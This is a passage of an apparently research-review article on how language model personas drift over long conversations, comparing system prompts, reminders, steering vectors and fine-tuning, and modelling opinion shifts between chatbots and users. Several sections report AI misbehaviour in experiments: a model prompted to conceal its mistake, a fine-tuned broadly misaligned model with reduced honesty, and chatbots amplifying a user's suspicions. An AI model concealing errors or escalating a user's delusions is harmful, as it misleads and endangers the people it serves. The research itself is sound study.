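DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became somewhat warmer but kept most of their coldness. The sarcastic and cold personas both moved toward the default character about twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment.

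Reani and colleagues interpret this as the model returning to the manner its developers prefer, which would limit users who have good reasons to want a detached assistant. However, both personas were less pleasant than the default, so a general tendency toward pleasantness would produce the same result. Testing a persona warmer than the default would distinguish the two explanations, because the persona should become less warm over time if the model is returning to its default.

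The software also used a sliding window, which drops older parts of a long conversation. If it dropped the system prompt too, that alone would have made the persona fade. Gemini stayed sarcastic in the same software, which counts against this explanation, but it could have done so by copying its own earlier replies.

In February 2026, a personal agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to its user's greeting by talking about Paul as if he were somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software, which included Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but accidentally left it out when the session resumed. The earlier conversation, in which the model had spoken as Paul, was still in the context.

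Fraile Navarro first suspected the "heartbeats", automatic messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for new tasks. But the agent didn't fail in any of 46 tests with heartbeats and Paul's description in place. In the main experiment, sessions received between one and 15 heartbeats and then the original greeting. The agent failed, for example by treating Paul as a third party, in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 with it. All ten sessions with one heartbeat failed, so repeated heartbeats weren't necessary to cause the failure.

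The agent sometimes kept the persona after losing the description. When the preceding exchange was a human conversation full of details about Paul, the agent didn't treat Paul as somebody else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the description brought the persona back in ten out of ten sessions.

The change could be hard to notice. When the user insisted that they were talking to the agent, it sometimes resumed a normal conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 of these apparently recovered agents who they were. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had Paul's description.

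The others mostly identified themselves as Claude. They may have reverted to the model's default character, or they may have adopted the identity in their instructions, since they still had the system prompt of Claude Code, the program they were running in. The study covers only one model in one kind of software, but it does show that the current system prompt can override a persona from the earlier conversation. It is less clear why the sarcastic personas faded in long conversations.

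### An equation for drift

Whether drift grows without limit or settles at some level is a question about how each turn depends on the one before. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models rewrite a passage for eight turns as three bullet points in an academic tone. Meanwhile, the user kept making conflicting requests, such as to add a personal anecdote. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They measured the difference, D, with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and rises as they differ. They then fitted this equation to the change in D from one turn to the next:

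ΔD = a + bD + noise

On average, D stops changing when a + bD = 0, which gives an equilibrium of −a/b. If b is negative, D tends to rise when it is below this level and fall when it is above.

For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so the equilibrium is 15.507/1.049, or about 14.78. If D starts at 5 and there is no noise, it changes by 15.507 − 1.049 × 5 = 10.26 and reaches 15.26. The next change is 15.507 − 1.049 × 15.26 = −0.50, which takes it to 14.76. The table compares this case with an invented example and with the fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B when it received reminders.

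| Example | a | b | −a/b | Start | 1 turn later | 2 turns later | 3 turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, slow | 2 | −0.25 | 8 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.507 | −1.049 | 14.78 | 5 | 15.26 | 14.76 | 14.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | 42.927 | −2.444 | 17.56 | 18 | 16.94 | 18.47 | 16.25 |

Each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b. In the invented example, three quarters of the distance remains after each turn, so drift would seem to grow steadily in a short conversation. For the 70B model, almost none remains after one turn. For the 8B model with reminders, D lands on the other side of the supposed equilibrium each turn, 44% farther away than before. D settles only if b is between −2 and 0, so a negative b is not enough.

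Random variation around a fixed level would also produce the negative values of b that Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force pulling the model back, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. If every turn were independent of the last, the expected b would be −1 and the equation would explain half the variation in ΔD. For the 70B model, b is −1.049 and the equation explains 49% of the variation.

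The model may therefore have differed from GPT-4.1 by a stable amount from the start, with each turn varying around that amount. This fits the finding that a reply's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message. It would also mean the equilibrium partly reflects how different the two models are, not only how far one has drifted.

### When reminders help

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found a longer decline. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each play a student with ADHD telling a friend, played by another model, about the school day. The 1,200 conversations each had 28 turns, half by the student. After every four turns, four models rated the student's latest messages on a 0-to-54 clinical scale of ADHD symptoms. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

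Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24, and others only when the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. A reminder could be a brief instruction to remember the persona, a repeat of the full description, or advice from a separate model. That model was given the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, and it wrote two to four sentences on what to change.

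| Reminder | Turn 4 | Turn 28 | Slower decline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Brief, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Brief, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after the first reminders could take effect. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, so a reminder's content mattered more than its timing. But the model that wrote the specific instructions worked from the same 18 symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success. The advantage of those instructions might be smaller on a measure that the model wasn't given.

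Some of the decline may also be normal in conversation. A real student who had already described losing their homework might move on to something else, and the judges would then see fewer symptoms. The study had no human students for comparison.

Scores were still falling at the end, which seems to conflict with the idea of an equilibrium. Leins and colleagues point out that they measured something different and that a partner in a task keeps bringing up the goal, whereas the friend never restated the persona. The two results may also be compatible. Without reminders, the score fell by roughly eight points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points per rating. This pattern would fit a slow approach to a low equilibrium, which 28 turns may have been too few to reach.

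Reminders had mixed effects in the earlier experiments by Dongre and colleagues. They lowered average divergence by 6–12% when models played customers in simulated service conversations, but in the rewriting task, the fitted equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose with reminders from 14.8 to 15.7. This model is an exception to what the researchers describe as a consistent reduction.

Ding and colleagues got a much larger effect after coding sessions by inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer a request with a single command. In a test with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 out of 3 without the exchange and 2.91 with it.

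The researchers also tested placebos, which were exchanges with the same structure that asked for things like unit conversions or short headings. These raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly exchange can undo some of the drift. The reminder's content accounted for the rest of the improvement. That extra gain is not very impressive, because the reminder told the model not to have preferences and the judge then checked whether it claimed any. The reminder also raised the scores of models that hadn't drifted, as an ordinary instruction would. When the researchers tested strict formatting instead, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder. Models followed the required format 89% of the time with the placebo and 90% with the reminder, compared with 82% with neither.

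The effect on answers about preferences was still close to its maximum 100 messages later. In the ADHD study by Leins and colleagues, by contrast, the student's score fell by about five points over intervals without a reminder and stayed almost level over intervals with one. They removed each reminder from the context after one reply, while the exchange used by Ding and colleagues stayed in the context. But staying in the context isn't enough to make an effect last. When Ding and colleagues instead repeated the session's original goal, that message also stayed in the context, but its effect faded.

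## How long prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning hold

A developer who wants a model to stay cheerful can write that into the system prompt, add a steering vector to the model's activations, or fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training. In tests of five to twenty exchanges, prompts often lost their effect while the replies stayed fluent. Steering vectors tended to keep their effect, but some made the model repeat itself until its replies were useless. There is hardly any direct evidence on how long a fine-tuned character lasts when a user pushes against it. The users in these tests were all language models or fixed scripts.

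### What to expect at the twentieth exchange

Suppose a system prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning each give one copy of a model the same cheerful character, and a gloomy user talks to each copy for 20 exchanges. The system prompt appears only once, at the start of the context, so its share of the text shrinks with every exchange. If the prompted copy's cheerfulness depended on that share, it would be much less cheerful by the twentieth exchange, unless it copied its own early replies.

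Unlike a prompt, a steering vector does not become a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. The software adds it to the activations with the same strength at every token, so its effect should stay about the same throughout. Its side effects also persist, and they can compound. If the vector makes the model slightly more likely to repeat a phrase, each repetition becomes part of the context and makes the next one more likely still.

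Fine-tuned weights also affect every token, so a longer context doesn't dilute them. But the weights determine how the model responds to its context, which includes the gloomy messages. A model that learned to be cheerful in short, friendly chats may have learned nothing about how to respond in long, gloomy ones. Its character should last as long as the conversation resembles its training, but may or may not last after that.

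### When the user pulls the other way

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well prompts and steering vectors steer a model toward a value when a simulated user pushes for the same value as the developer or the opposing one. They used two pairs of opposing values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction and security, as when personal freedom conflicts with what society expects, and universalism and power, as when protecting somebody else conflicts with getting ahead. They wrote five scenarios for each pair and treated both values in a pair as legitimate.

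The tested models were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 4 31B played the user for ten exchanges. The researchers compared four ways of giving the model a value:

- **Prompt:** a system prompt encourages the value.
- **Adaptive prompt:** another model checks each reply and adds a corrective instruction if the reply has drifted, with firmer wording for larger drift.
- **Steering vector:** the software adds the difference between the model's average activations on texts expressing one value and on texts expressing the other. This standard method is called contrastive activation addition.
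- **Adaptive vector:** the software adds the same vector, but more strongly when the model's activations point away from the target value.

With the unsteered conversations, this made 570 combinations of model, scenario, method and direction, each of which they ran five times.

To track the values over a conversation, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. A reply's score is the estimate for one value minus the estimate for its opposite. They scored each finished reply by running it through the model again without steering, so that the steering vector couldn't affect the score directly.

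The probe is only moderately accurate. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly 82–84% of the time. The researchers trained it on standalone texts, and nobody checked its scores for conversations against human judgement. A small change in score during one conversation is therefore weak evidence compared with a pattern across models and methods.

Without instructions from the user or the developer, all three models favoured universalism over power and, more strongly, self-direction over security. When only the user pushed, the models tended to follow, and on average they then favoured power over universalism, but not security over self-direction. A developer push in the same direction as the user's added little for the two smaller models, though prompts did add something for Llama 70B.

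The developer and the user pushed for opposing values in 48 cases, counting each combination of model, pair of values, method and assignment of sides as one case. In 39 of them, the average score was on the side of the value the model already favoured. Whether the developer or the user was pushing for that value made no systematic difference. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines whether the developer or the user prevails.

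The two pushes may instead have roughly cancelled out. The models started on the favoured side, so a model that hardly moved would still count as a win for the favoured value. The 48 cases share three models and ten scenarios, so they provide fewer than 48 independent tests.

### Fluent drift and stable nonsense

The clearest test of whether a method lasts comes from conversations in which the developer and the user both pushed for the value the model didn't favour. Any movement toward the favoured value was reversion, because nobody was arguing for it. In the table, the first number is the change in score between the first reply and the tenth, and it is positive if the model moved back toward its favoured value. The second is the average coherence of the replies out of 100, as rated by another language model.

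| Model and target value | Prompt | Adaptive prompt | Steering vector | Adaptive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, power | +0.41 / 83 | +0.13 / 78 | −0.98 / 61 | −0.05 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, power | +1.15 / 93 | +0.18 / 93 | −0.13 / 85 | −0.11 / 93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, power | +0.94 / 93 | +0.56 / 93 | −0.44 / 92 | −0.12 / 93 |
| Qwen3 14B, security | −0.09 / 79 | −0.39 / 81 | −0.06 / 25 | −0.86 / 46 |
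| Llama 3.1 8B, security | +1.25 / 93 | +1.04 / 93 | −0.48 / 29 | −0.37 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, security | +0.89 / 93 | +0.92 / 93 | −0.14 / 79 | −0.14 / 84 |

Both kinds of prompt became less effective over the conversation in five of the six rows, while the replies stayed about as coherent as unsteered ones. Llama 8B moved toward power for the first three or four exchanges, then reversed, and by the seventh it favored universalism again, even though its system prompt and user were still pushing for power. A developer who read only the first few replies would have thought the prompt was working.

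The effects of the steering vectors did not weaken in any row, but some of these results are weak evidence of stability. With the ordinary vector for security, Qwen's coherence fell to 25 because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A model that keeps writing the same sentence will get much the same score every time, so a stable score doesn't show that its values are stable. The two Llama models steered toward power provide better evidence, because they remained coherent and their scores moved slightly further in the intended direction.

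The same Llama models became less coherent when the researchers steered them toward universalism, a value the models already favoured. Llama 8B's coherence fell to about 24 with the ordinary vector. So a vector can work in one direction and damage the text in the other, and the model's preferences don't predict which direction will cause the damage. The researchers had already chosen the smallest strength that clearly changed each model's values, because larger ones damaged the text more. The adaptive vector usually reduced the damage without removing it.

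Some of the drops in score had causes other than a prompt gradually wearing off. In one set of conversations, the prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction, while the user pushed for security. Qwen's score started at 2.10 and had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second exchange. The user's first message was the same in every conversation, and the pushing began only with the second, so Qwen was probably responding to the user. Its score also fell by 0.87 points when neither side had been told to push, so part of the drop had nothing to do with the prompt. Llama 70B's score declined more steadily, from 1.13 to 0.40, and Llama 8B's did not decline.

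### Steering without the repetition

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test without an opponent. They steered Qwen3 8B toward five concepts, one at a time, over 20 exchanges. The opening request was followed by a fixed series of prompts that suited any subject but required the model to remember what it had said. A reply counted as a success if another model judged that it expressed the concept and was fluent.

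With a system prompt, the success rate fell from 91% in the first reply to 71% in the last. It fell from 36% to 10% with contrastive activation addition, and from 52% to 37% with Linear-AcT, which adjusts activations at several layers. With the researchers' own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), it fell from 93% to 80%.

Prompting declined because the replies expressed the concept less often, though they remained fluent. CCS declined because its replies became less fluent, even as the share that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%. Liscio and colleagues found much the same difference with values. Standard activation addition failed in most first replies and then got worse as the model got stuck repeating itself, so it is a poor guide to what steering can do over time.

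CCS is an attempt to remove what doesn't belong in a steering vector. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for sadness from sad stories about hospitals and neutral stories about sport. The difference between the two averages will contain some hospital as well as sadness, and the software will add both to every token. CCS works in three steps:

1. Average the activations for each of several concepts, then subtract the average of all these from the target concept's. This gives a first version of the vector.
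2. Find the directions in which activations for the target concept spread out widely from the overall average while those for the other concepts stay close to it.
3. Keep only the part of the vector that lies along those directions.

To test the filter, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples from a single group of topics. Compared with using a balanced set of examples, this lowered the unfiltered vector's score by 46% and the filtered vector's by 12%. They tested only single replies, but an impurity in the vector should matter more in a long conversation, because its effects on earlier replies remain in the context.

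CCS's lead over prompting at the end is less certain, because the researchers were testing their own method and used only one model and five concepts. The tests also included no pushback, so they don't show which method would hold up against it.

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only where it's needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares an ordinary vector with two selective methods, which first measure how far each token's activations already point in the desired direction. Suppose the threshold is 4, and two tokens measure 3 and 5. An ordinary vector of length 2 moves them to 5 and 7. Both selective methods leave the 5 alone. The first moves the 3 to a chosen target, such as 6, and the second reflects it across the threshold to 5. Activation capping would raise the 3 only to the threshold,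 4.

In this experiment, the system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B either to conceal a mistake it had made or to be dismissive, while the researchers steered it the opposite way, toward honesty or compassion. A second copy of the model played the user. The researchers ran 20 conversations about mistakes, each with five exchanges, and 40 with a distressed user, each with ten.

All three methods restored honesty and compassion despite the system prompt. The ordinary vector caused the most repetition, and with it, replies to distressed users became less coherent over the ten exchanges. Replies stayed coherent with the selective methods. The reflecting method caused the least repetition, and in the honesty test, replies were about as repetitive as those of an unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

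These results may look better than those of Liscio and colleagues partly because of the traits chosen. Developers train models to be honest and compassionate, so the vector pushed them toward their default character. Steering a model away from its default for ten exchanges is probably harder. Herbster and colleagues also tried honesty steering in a version of Among Us, in which two impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew. When they steered only the impostors, the crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with one selective method and 80% with the other. Honesty steering therefore kept working over many turns, even in a game that rewards lying.

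*DIAL* (2026) describes a method that combines a written instruction with steering. A small added network reads the instruction and calculates a separate adjustment for each token, so the instruction's effect doesn't depend on a passage far back in the context. A strength setting of 1 is meant to reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt, and a setting of 2 is meant to double the prompt's effect on each token's log-probability.

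The network was trained only on single replies, yet *DIAL* reports that it has an advantage in conversations of several turns, where an instruction given once tends to lose its effect. Steering may therefore last without training on long conversations. When the researchers combined a persona prompt with the network at the greater strength of 2, Gemma 2 9B's persona score rose from 92.6 to 94.8 in single replies, but its coherence fell from 84 to 68.

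### Adding evidence to a prior

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an equation that puts context and steering on the same scale. The researchers filled a model's context with up to 128 short exchanges in which the user asked whether the model would say a certain statement. In each exchange, the model appeared to answer yes or no as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The researchers then asked a new question and measured how likely the model was to answer as the persona. They repeated this with steering vectors of different strengths, pushing the model toward or away from the persona.

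They describe the result in log odds, the natural logarithm of the persona's probability divided by the default's. Log odds of 0 mean that the two are equally likely, and negative values favour the default. The equation is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, the log odds before any examples or steering. The steering strength is m, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much they count. Because α, in the exponent, is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

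Steering therefore shifts the starting point, while examples add evidence on top. The persona overtakes the default when the log odds reach 0, which happens at

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

As an illustration with invented numbers, let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of N. Suppose the prior favours the default by 4, and steering toward the default raises this to 6. The table shows the probability that the model answers as the persona.

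| Examples (N) | Evidence (√N) | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 3 | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| 25 | 5 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 36 | 6 | 88.1% | 50.0% |

The new persona becomes as likely as the original character after 16 examples without steering and after 36 with it. Another two units of steering would delay the change by a further 28 examples, but no fixed amount prevents it if consistent evidence keeps coming. The change can also be quite sudden, so a character that seems secure after nine examples may be gone after 25.

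The equation fits well in the setting it was designed for. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour at some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour, and the fit was similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The equation holds only for moderate steering. With very strong vectors, the models became equally likely to say yes or no, even after many examples. This may be the same breakdown that causes loops in longer replies.

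The same kind of sum would explain why the favoured value usually won in the experiment by Liscio and colleagues. If the user and the developer add about equal amounts to opposite sides, the outcome depends on the prior. The sum doesn't explain why prompts faded even when the user and the developer pushed the same way, since the evidence should then have kept growing.

The examples in this equation also differ from turns in a conversation. Each example contained a ready-made answer in the persona's voice, as if the model had already been acting that way. In a real chat, the model writes its own replies, and every reply in its default character should count against the persona. Under the equation's assumptions, examples that fit the default cancel out examples that fit the persona. If 12 of 16 examples fit the persona and four fit the default, the evidence in the illustration is (12 − 4)/√16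 = 2, half of what 16 examples that all fit the persona would provide. Bigelow and colleagues tested only sets in which every example fit the persona.

If this carries over to conversation, a user could argue for 20 exchanges without changing a model's character, as long as the model keeps answering in character. Once the model gives in, its own reply would become evidence against that character. This may be one reason Claude Sonnet 5 rarely gave in to a false claim after resisting it for 20 exchanges.

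### Character in the weights

The developer can't forget to include fine-tuning and the user can't delete it, but a trained disposition can stop showing in the replies even while it remains in the weights. In the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, fewer than 128 examples in the context were enough to bring out several personas that post-training suppresses, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few. These contexts are artificial, but they show that text alone can outweigh a trained disposition.

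Liscio and colleagues provide weaker evidence from conversation. On average, ten exchanges with a pushy user overcame the models' weaker preference but not their stronger one. These preferences came from training, but pretraining may have produced them as much as post-training did, so this isn't a test of a deliberately trained character.

Steering can also counteract fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial data. On the MASK honesty test, it scored 46.2%, compared with 56.3% for the original model. Steering with the original model's honesty vector raised the score to 79.4% with one selective method and 74.6% with the other. The fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour without removing its internal direction for honesty. MASK doesn't test long conversations, so the experiment doesn't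 show how either effect changes over time.

Fine-tuning may also affect less of a reply than a change to the weights would suggest. Herbster and colleagues cite Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. If character training worked the same way, a model that began a reply out of character might stay that way for the rest of it. Qi and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the new data are harmless, so a trained character that lasts through a conversation may still be lost in later training.

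Bigelow and colleagues' equation suggests two ways fine-tuning could help a model keep its character, though they didn't study fine-tuning. It could strengthen the prior, as steering does, or it could reduce γ, so that contrary examples count for less. In the illustration, raising the prior from 4 to 6 delays the change from 16 examples to 36. Halving γ delays it to 64, because the examples must then add up to twice as much. Training on short chats might only strengthen the prior. Training on long conversations in which the user pushes for another character could reduce γ, though it might also make the model ignore users who have good reasons to want something different.

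In 2025, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to train models to simulate human personas more consistently. This is the closest existing work, but learning to keep up whatever persona it is given doesn't necessarily teach a model to keep one character of its own when a user asks for another.

To compare the methods directly, researchers could give three copies of a model the same character, one by prompting, one by steering and one by fine-tuning, and adjust them until their first replies were equally in character. The same scripted user would then push each copy toward the opposite character. After one, ten and 20 exchanges, the researchers would ask the same question in a copy of each conversation. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

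### What a new chat inherits

A new chat includes nothing from earlier ones unless the product adds notes from them. A note such as "the user is vegetarian" works much like a line in a prompt. If the model had slowly become sarcastic in an earlier chat, the sarcasm would probably return only if the notes mentioned it or quoted that chat.

Jumle tested whether steering could do this job instead of notes. In Jumle (2026), *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, the software stores what a user's statement does to the model's activations and adds it back in a later chat. Suppose the user says "I can't stand jazz music." The method works as follows:

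1. Run an ordinary follow-up message, such as a request for new music, once after the statement and once after a reference text or no text at all.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, average the difference over the tokens of the follow-up, and store the result with a label for the kind of situation.
3. In a new chat, compare the current situation with the label. If they match closely enough, add the stored difference to the activations at three late layers.

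The experiment used two small models, Qwen3.5 2B and 9B, and 41 statements about facts, dislikes and other preferences. The matching worked well. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those without the memory.

With the stored activations, the models used a fact properly in at most 15% of the replies that called for it, whatever the strength, compared with 96–98% when the statement was in the context, as a written note would be. When asked for the name of the user's dog, which was Pepper, the 9B model answered "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and continued in that way. According to Jumle, this is because attention works out what a fact means afresh for each question, whereas a stored difference is a fixed average, which for a fact keeps only the word to say.

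Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian or an early riser, did better because they push replies in the same direction whatever the question. Jumle scored each reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the preference, and 0 if they did neither or made no sense. At moderate strength, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the statement was in the context. At twice that strength, the judge found 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent.

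Jumle's preregistered test required a gain at both strengths and a clear difference from the controls, and it failed. It passed when three judges from other model families voted on the replies, because these judges were less strict about coherence. The narrow range of useful strengths was also a problem for Liscio and colleagues.

Models sometimes recommended what the user disliked, depending on the reference text. Subtracting the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", removed the topic and left the attitude, and the models tended to avoid jazz. Subtracting the average of similar statements about rock, pop and other music removed the dislike and left the topic, and the larger model then suggested Miles Davis and Chet Baker to a user who couldn't stand jazz. Subtracting nothing usually had the same effect as subtracting the average.

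The models could also present a stored memory as a trait of their own, so a user's preference appeared in the next chat as the model's preference. Written notes avoid the problem with facts and gave much better results for preferences. But Jumle tested them only in single replies, and a note at the top of a long chat may lose its effect over time, as other prompts do.

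## What happens when both sides move

When a user and a model influence each other, they can settle between their starting positions, one can give way almost completely, or both can end up more extreme than either was at the start. They can't both become more extreme if they only move toward each other. At least one of them has to amplify, meaning it answers a position with a stronger version of it. There are signs of amplification in conversations between models and in the chat logs of users with delusional beliefs. But nobody has shown experimentally that a person and a language model drive each other to an extreme, and these users may have held their beliefs before the chats began.

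### A formula for two parties

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a formula for how opinions change in a group. In their formula, everyone moves toward the opinions of the people they talk to but is pulled back toward the opinion they started with. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a 2017 assessment that no other formula of this kind had been tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the fixed starting point a person's innate opinion and the changing one their expressed opinion. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to an innate opinion is the answer it gives in an empty context.

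Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them. On a scale of suspicion, the chatbot starts at 0 and the user at 1, and higher numbers mean stronger suspicion. After each exchange, both positions change:

chatbot's change = 0.4 × (user − chatbot) + 0.1 × (chatbot's start − chatbot)

user's change = 0.1 × (chatbot − user) + 0.1 × (user's start − user)

These numbers are illustrative. In this example, the chatbot closes more of the gap than the user because models seem to adapt more than users in both wording and stance. After one exchange, the chatbot is at 0.4 and the user at 0.9. After two, they are at 0.56 and 0.86. They eventually settle at about 0.67 and 0.83, where each one's pull toward the other balances the pull back to its own starting point. The table shows where they settle with other numbers.

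| Outcome | Chatbot moves toward | Share of gap closed: chatbot / user | Pull back: chatbot / user | Settles at: chatbot / user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even compromise | user's position | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Uneven compromise | user's position | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.67 / 0.83 |
| Near-surrender | user's position | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.02 / 0.1 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Escalation | 1.5 × user's position | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.50 / 1.25 |

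When one side gives way almost completely, the outcome resembles the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose chatbot moved considerably toward people who barely moved themselves. Instructing a chatbot to hold a position would act like a stronger pull back toward that position.

In the first three rows, each party's next position is a weighted average. In the uneven compromise, for example, the chatbot's next position is 50% its own current one, 40% the user's current one and 10% its own starting one. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so neither party can go above 1, however long they talk. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) shows more generally that the final opinions are weighted averages of the starting ones.

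In the last row, the chatbot aims at 1.5 times the user's position, so its weights add up to 120% and the limit no longer holds. The user ends up beyond their own starting point only if this factor is above 1.25, because the chatbot's pull back to 0 offsets some of the amplification. With a factor of 1.2, the chatbot settles at 0.92 and the user at 0.96. With a factor of 2, the chatbot settles at 4 and the user at 2.5, and with 2.5 or more they never settle.

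Escalation can also look like moderation at first. With a factor of 1.5, the user's suspicion falls to 0.88 in the first two exchanges, because the chatbot is still calmer than they are. Suspicion doesn't pass 1 until the tenth exchange and reaches 1.13 after 20. A researcher who stopped after five exchanges would conclude that the chatbot had calmed the user down.

Some amplification may occur when a model puts its position into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) assigned positions to language models and measured the positions expressed in their text. GPT models expressed more extreme positions than they were assigned, in both directions, while Claude mainly exaggerated negative ones. These distortions had much less effect on the final opinions of agents with a strong pull back to their starting position.

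### Debates between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. System prompts gave one model reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Each debate paired either two copies of the same model or two different models. The researchers used a program to turn each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic.

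The debates between copies began in much the same place and then separated, with each model's debates ending in a different region. Repeated debates ended in similar regions, as did discussions in which neither side had an assigned position. But the regions are broad. Ko and Geiping divided the distance from each model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints, and report ratios of 1.5 to 4.1. Their distance measure already includes that spread, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. In a separate test, the endpoints did cluster by model rather than by topic, though weakly.

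To see how partners affect each other, the researchers compared a model's final position after debating another model with its final position after debating a copy of itself. Suppose positions fall on a line, and model A ends at 0 with its copy while model B ends at 10 with its own. When A and B debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 6.

- **Pull** is how far a model moves toward its partner's usual endpoint, as a share of the distance between the two usual endpoints. The pull is 0.3 on A and 0.4 on B, so A has slightly more influence.
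- **Contraction** is how much the distance between the two shrinks. Here it goes from 10 to 3, a contraction of 70%.

With 384 numbers instead of one, the formulas are

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

where s is a model's endpoint with its own copy and m its endpoint with the other model.

Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash. Most pairs became more alike but remained distinct. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to move, with an average pull of 0.27, and it influenced all five of its partners more than they influenced it, though only barely for Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to move, at 0.67, but it had only one partner.

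Some of the pull may be chance. If A's debate with its copy happened to end unusually far from B, another debate would probably end closer to B even if B had no influence. Contraction doesn't have this problem, but two models in the same debate also look more alike because they are discussing the same subtopic. The clearest evidence of influence is that Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with Haiku than with their own copies.

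The models also rated their own agreement with the proposal after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral whichever side they were on, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. Models without an assigned side settled at different levels of agreement but didn't keep becoming more extreme.

The tone changed more, from dispute to something closer to mutual support. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1. Positivity rose from 0.16 to 0.48, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. The two sides are unlikely to have simply met in the middle if neither began that warm. Each model may have answered a friendly message with a slightly friendlier one, or both may have slipped out of their assigned roles into an agreeable default.

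### Spiritual bliss

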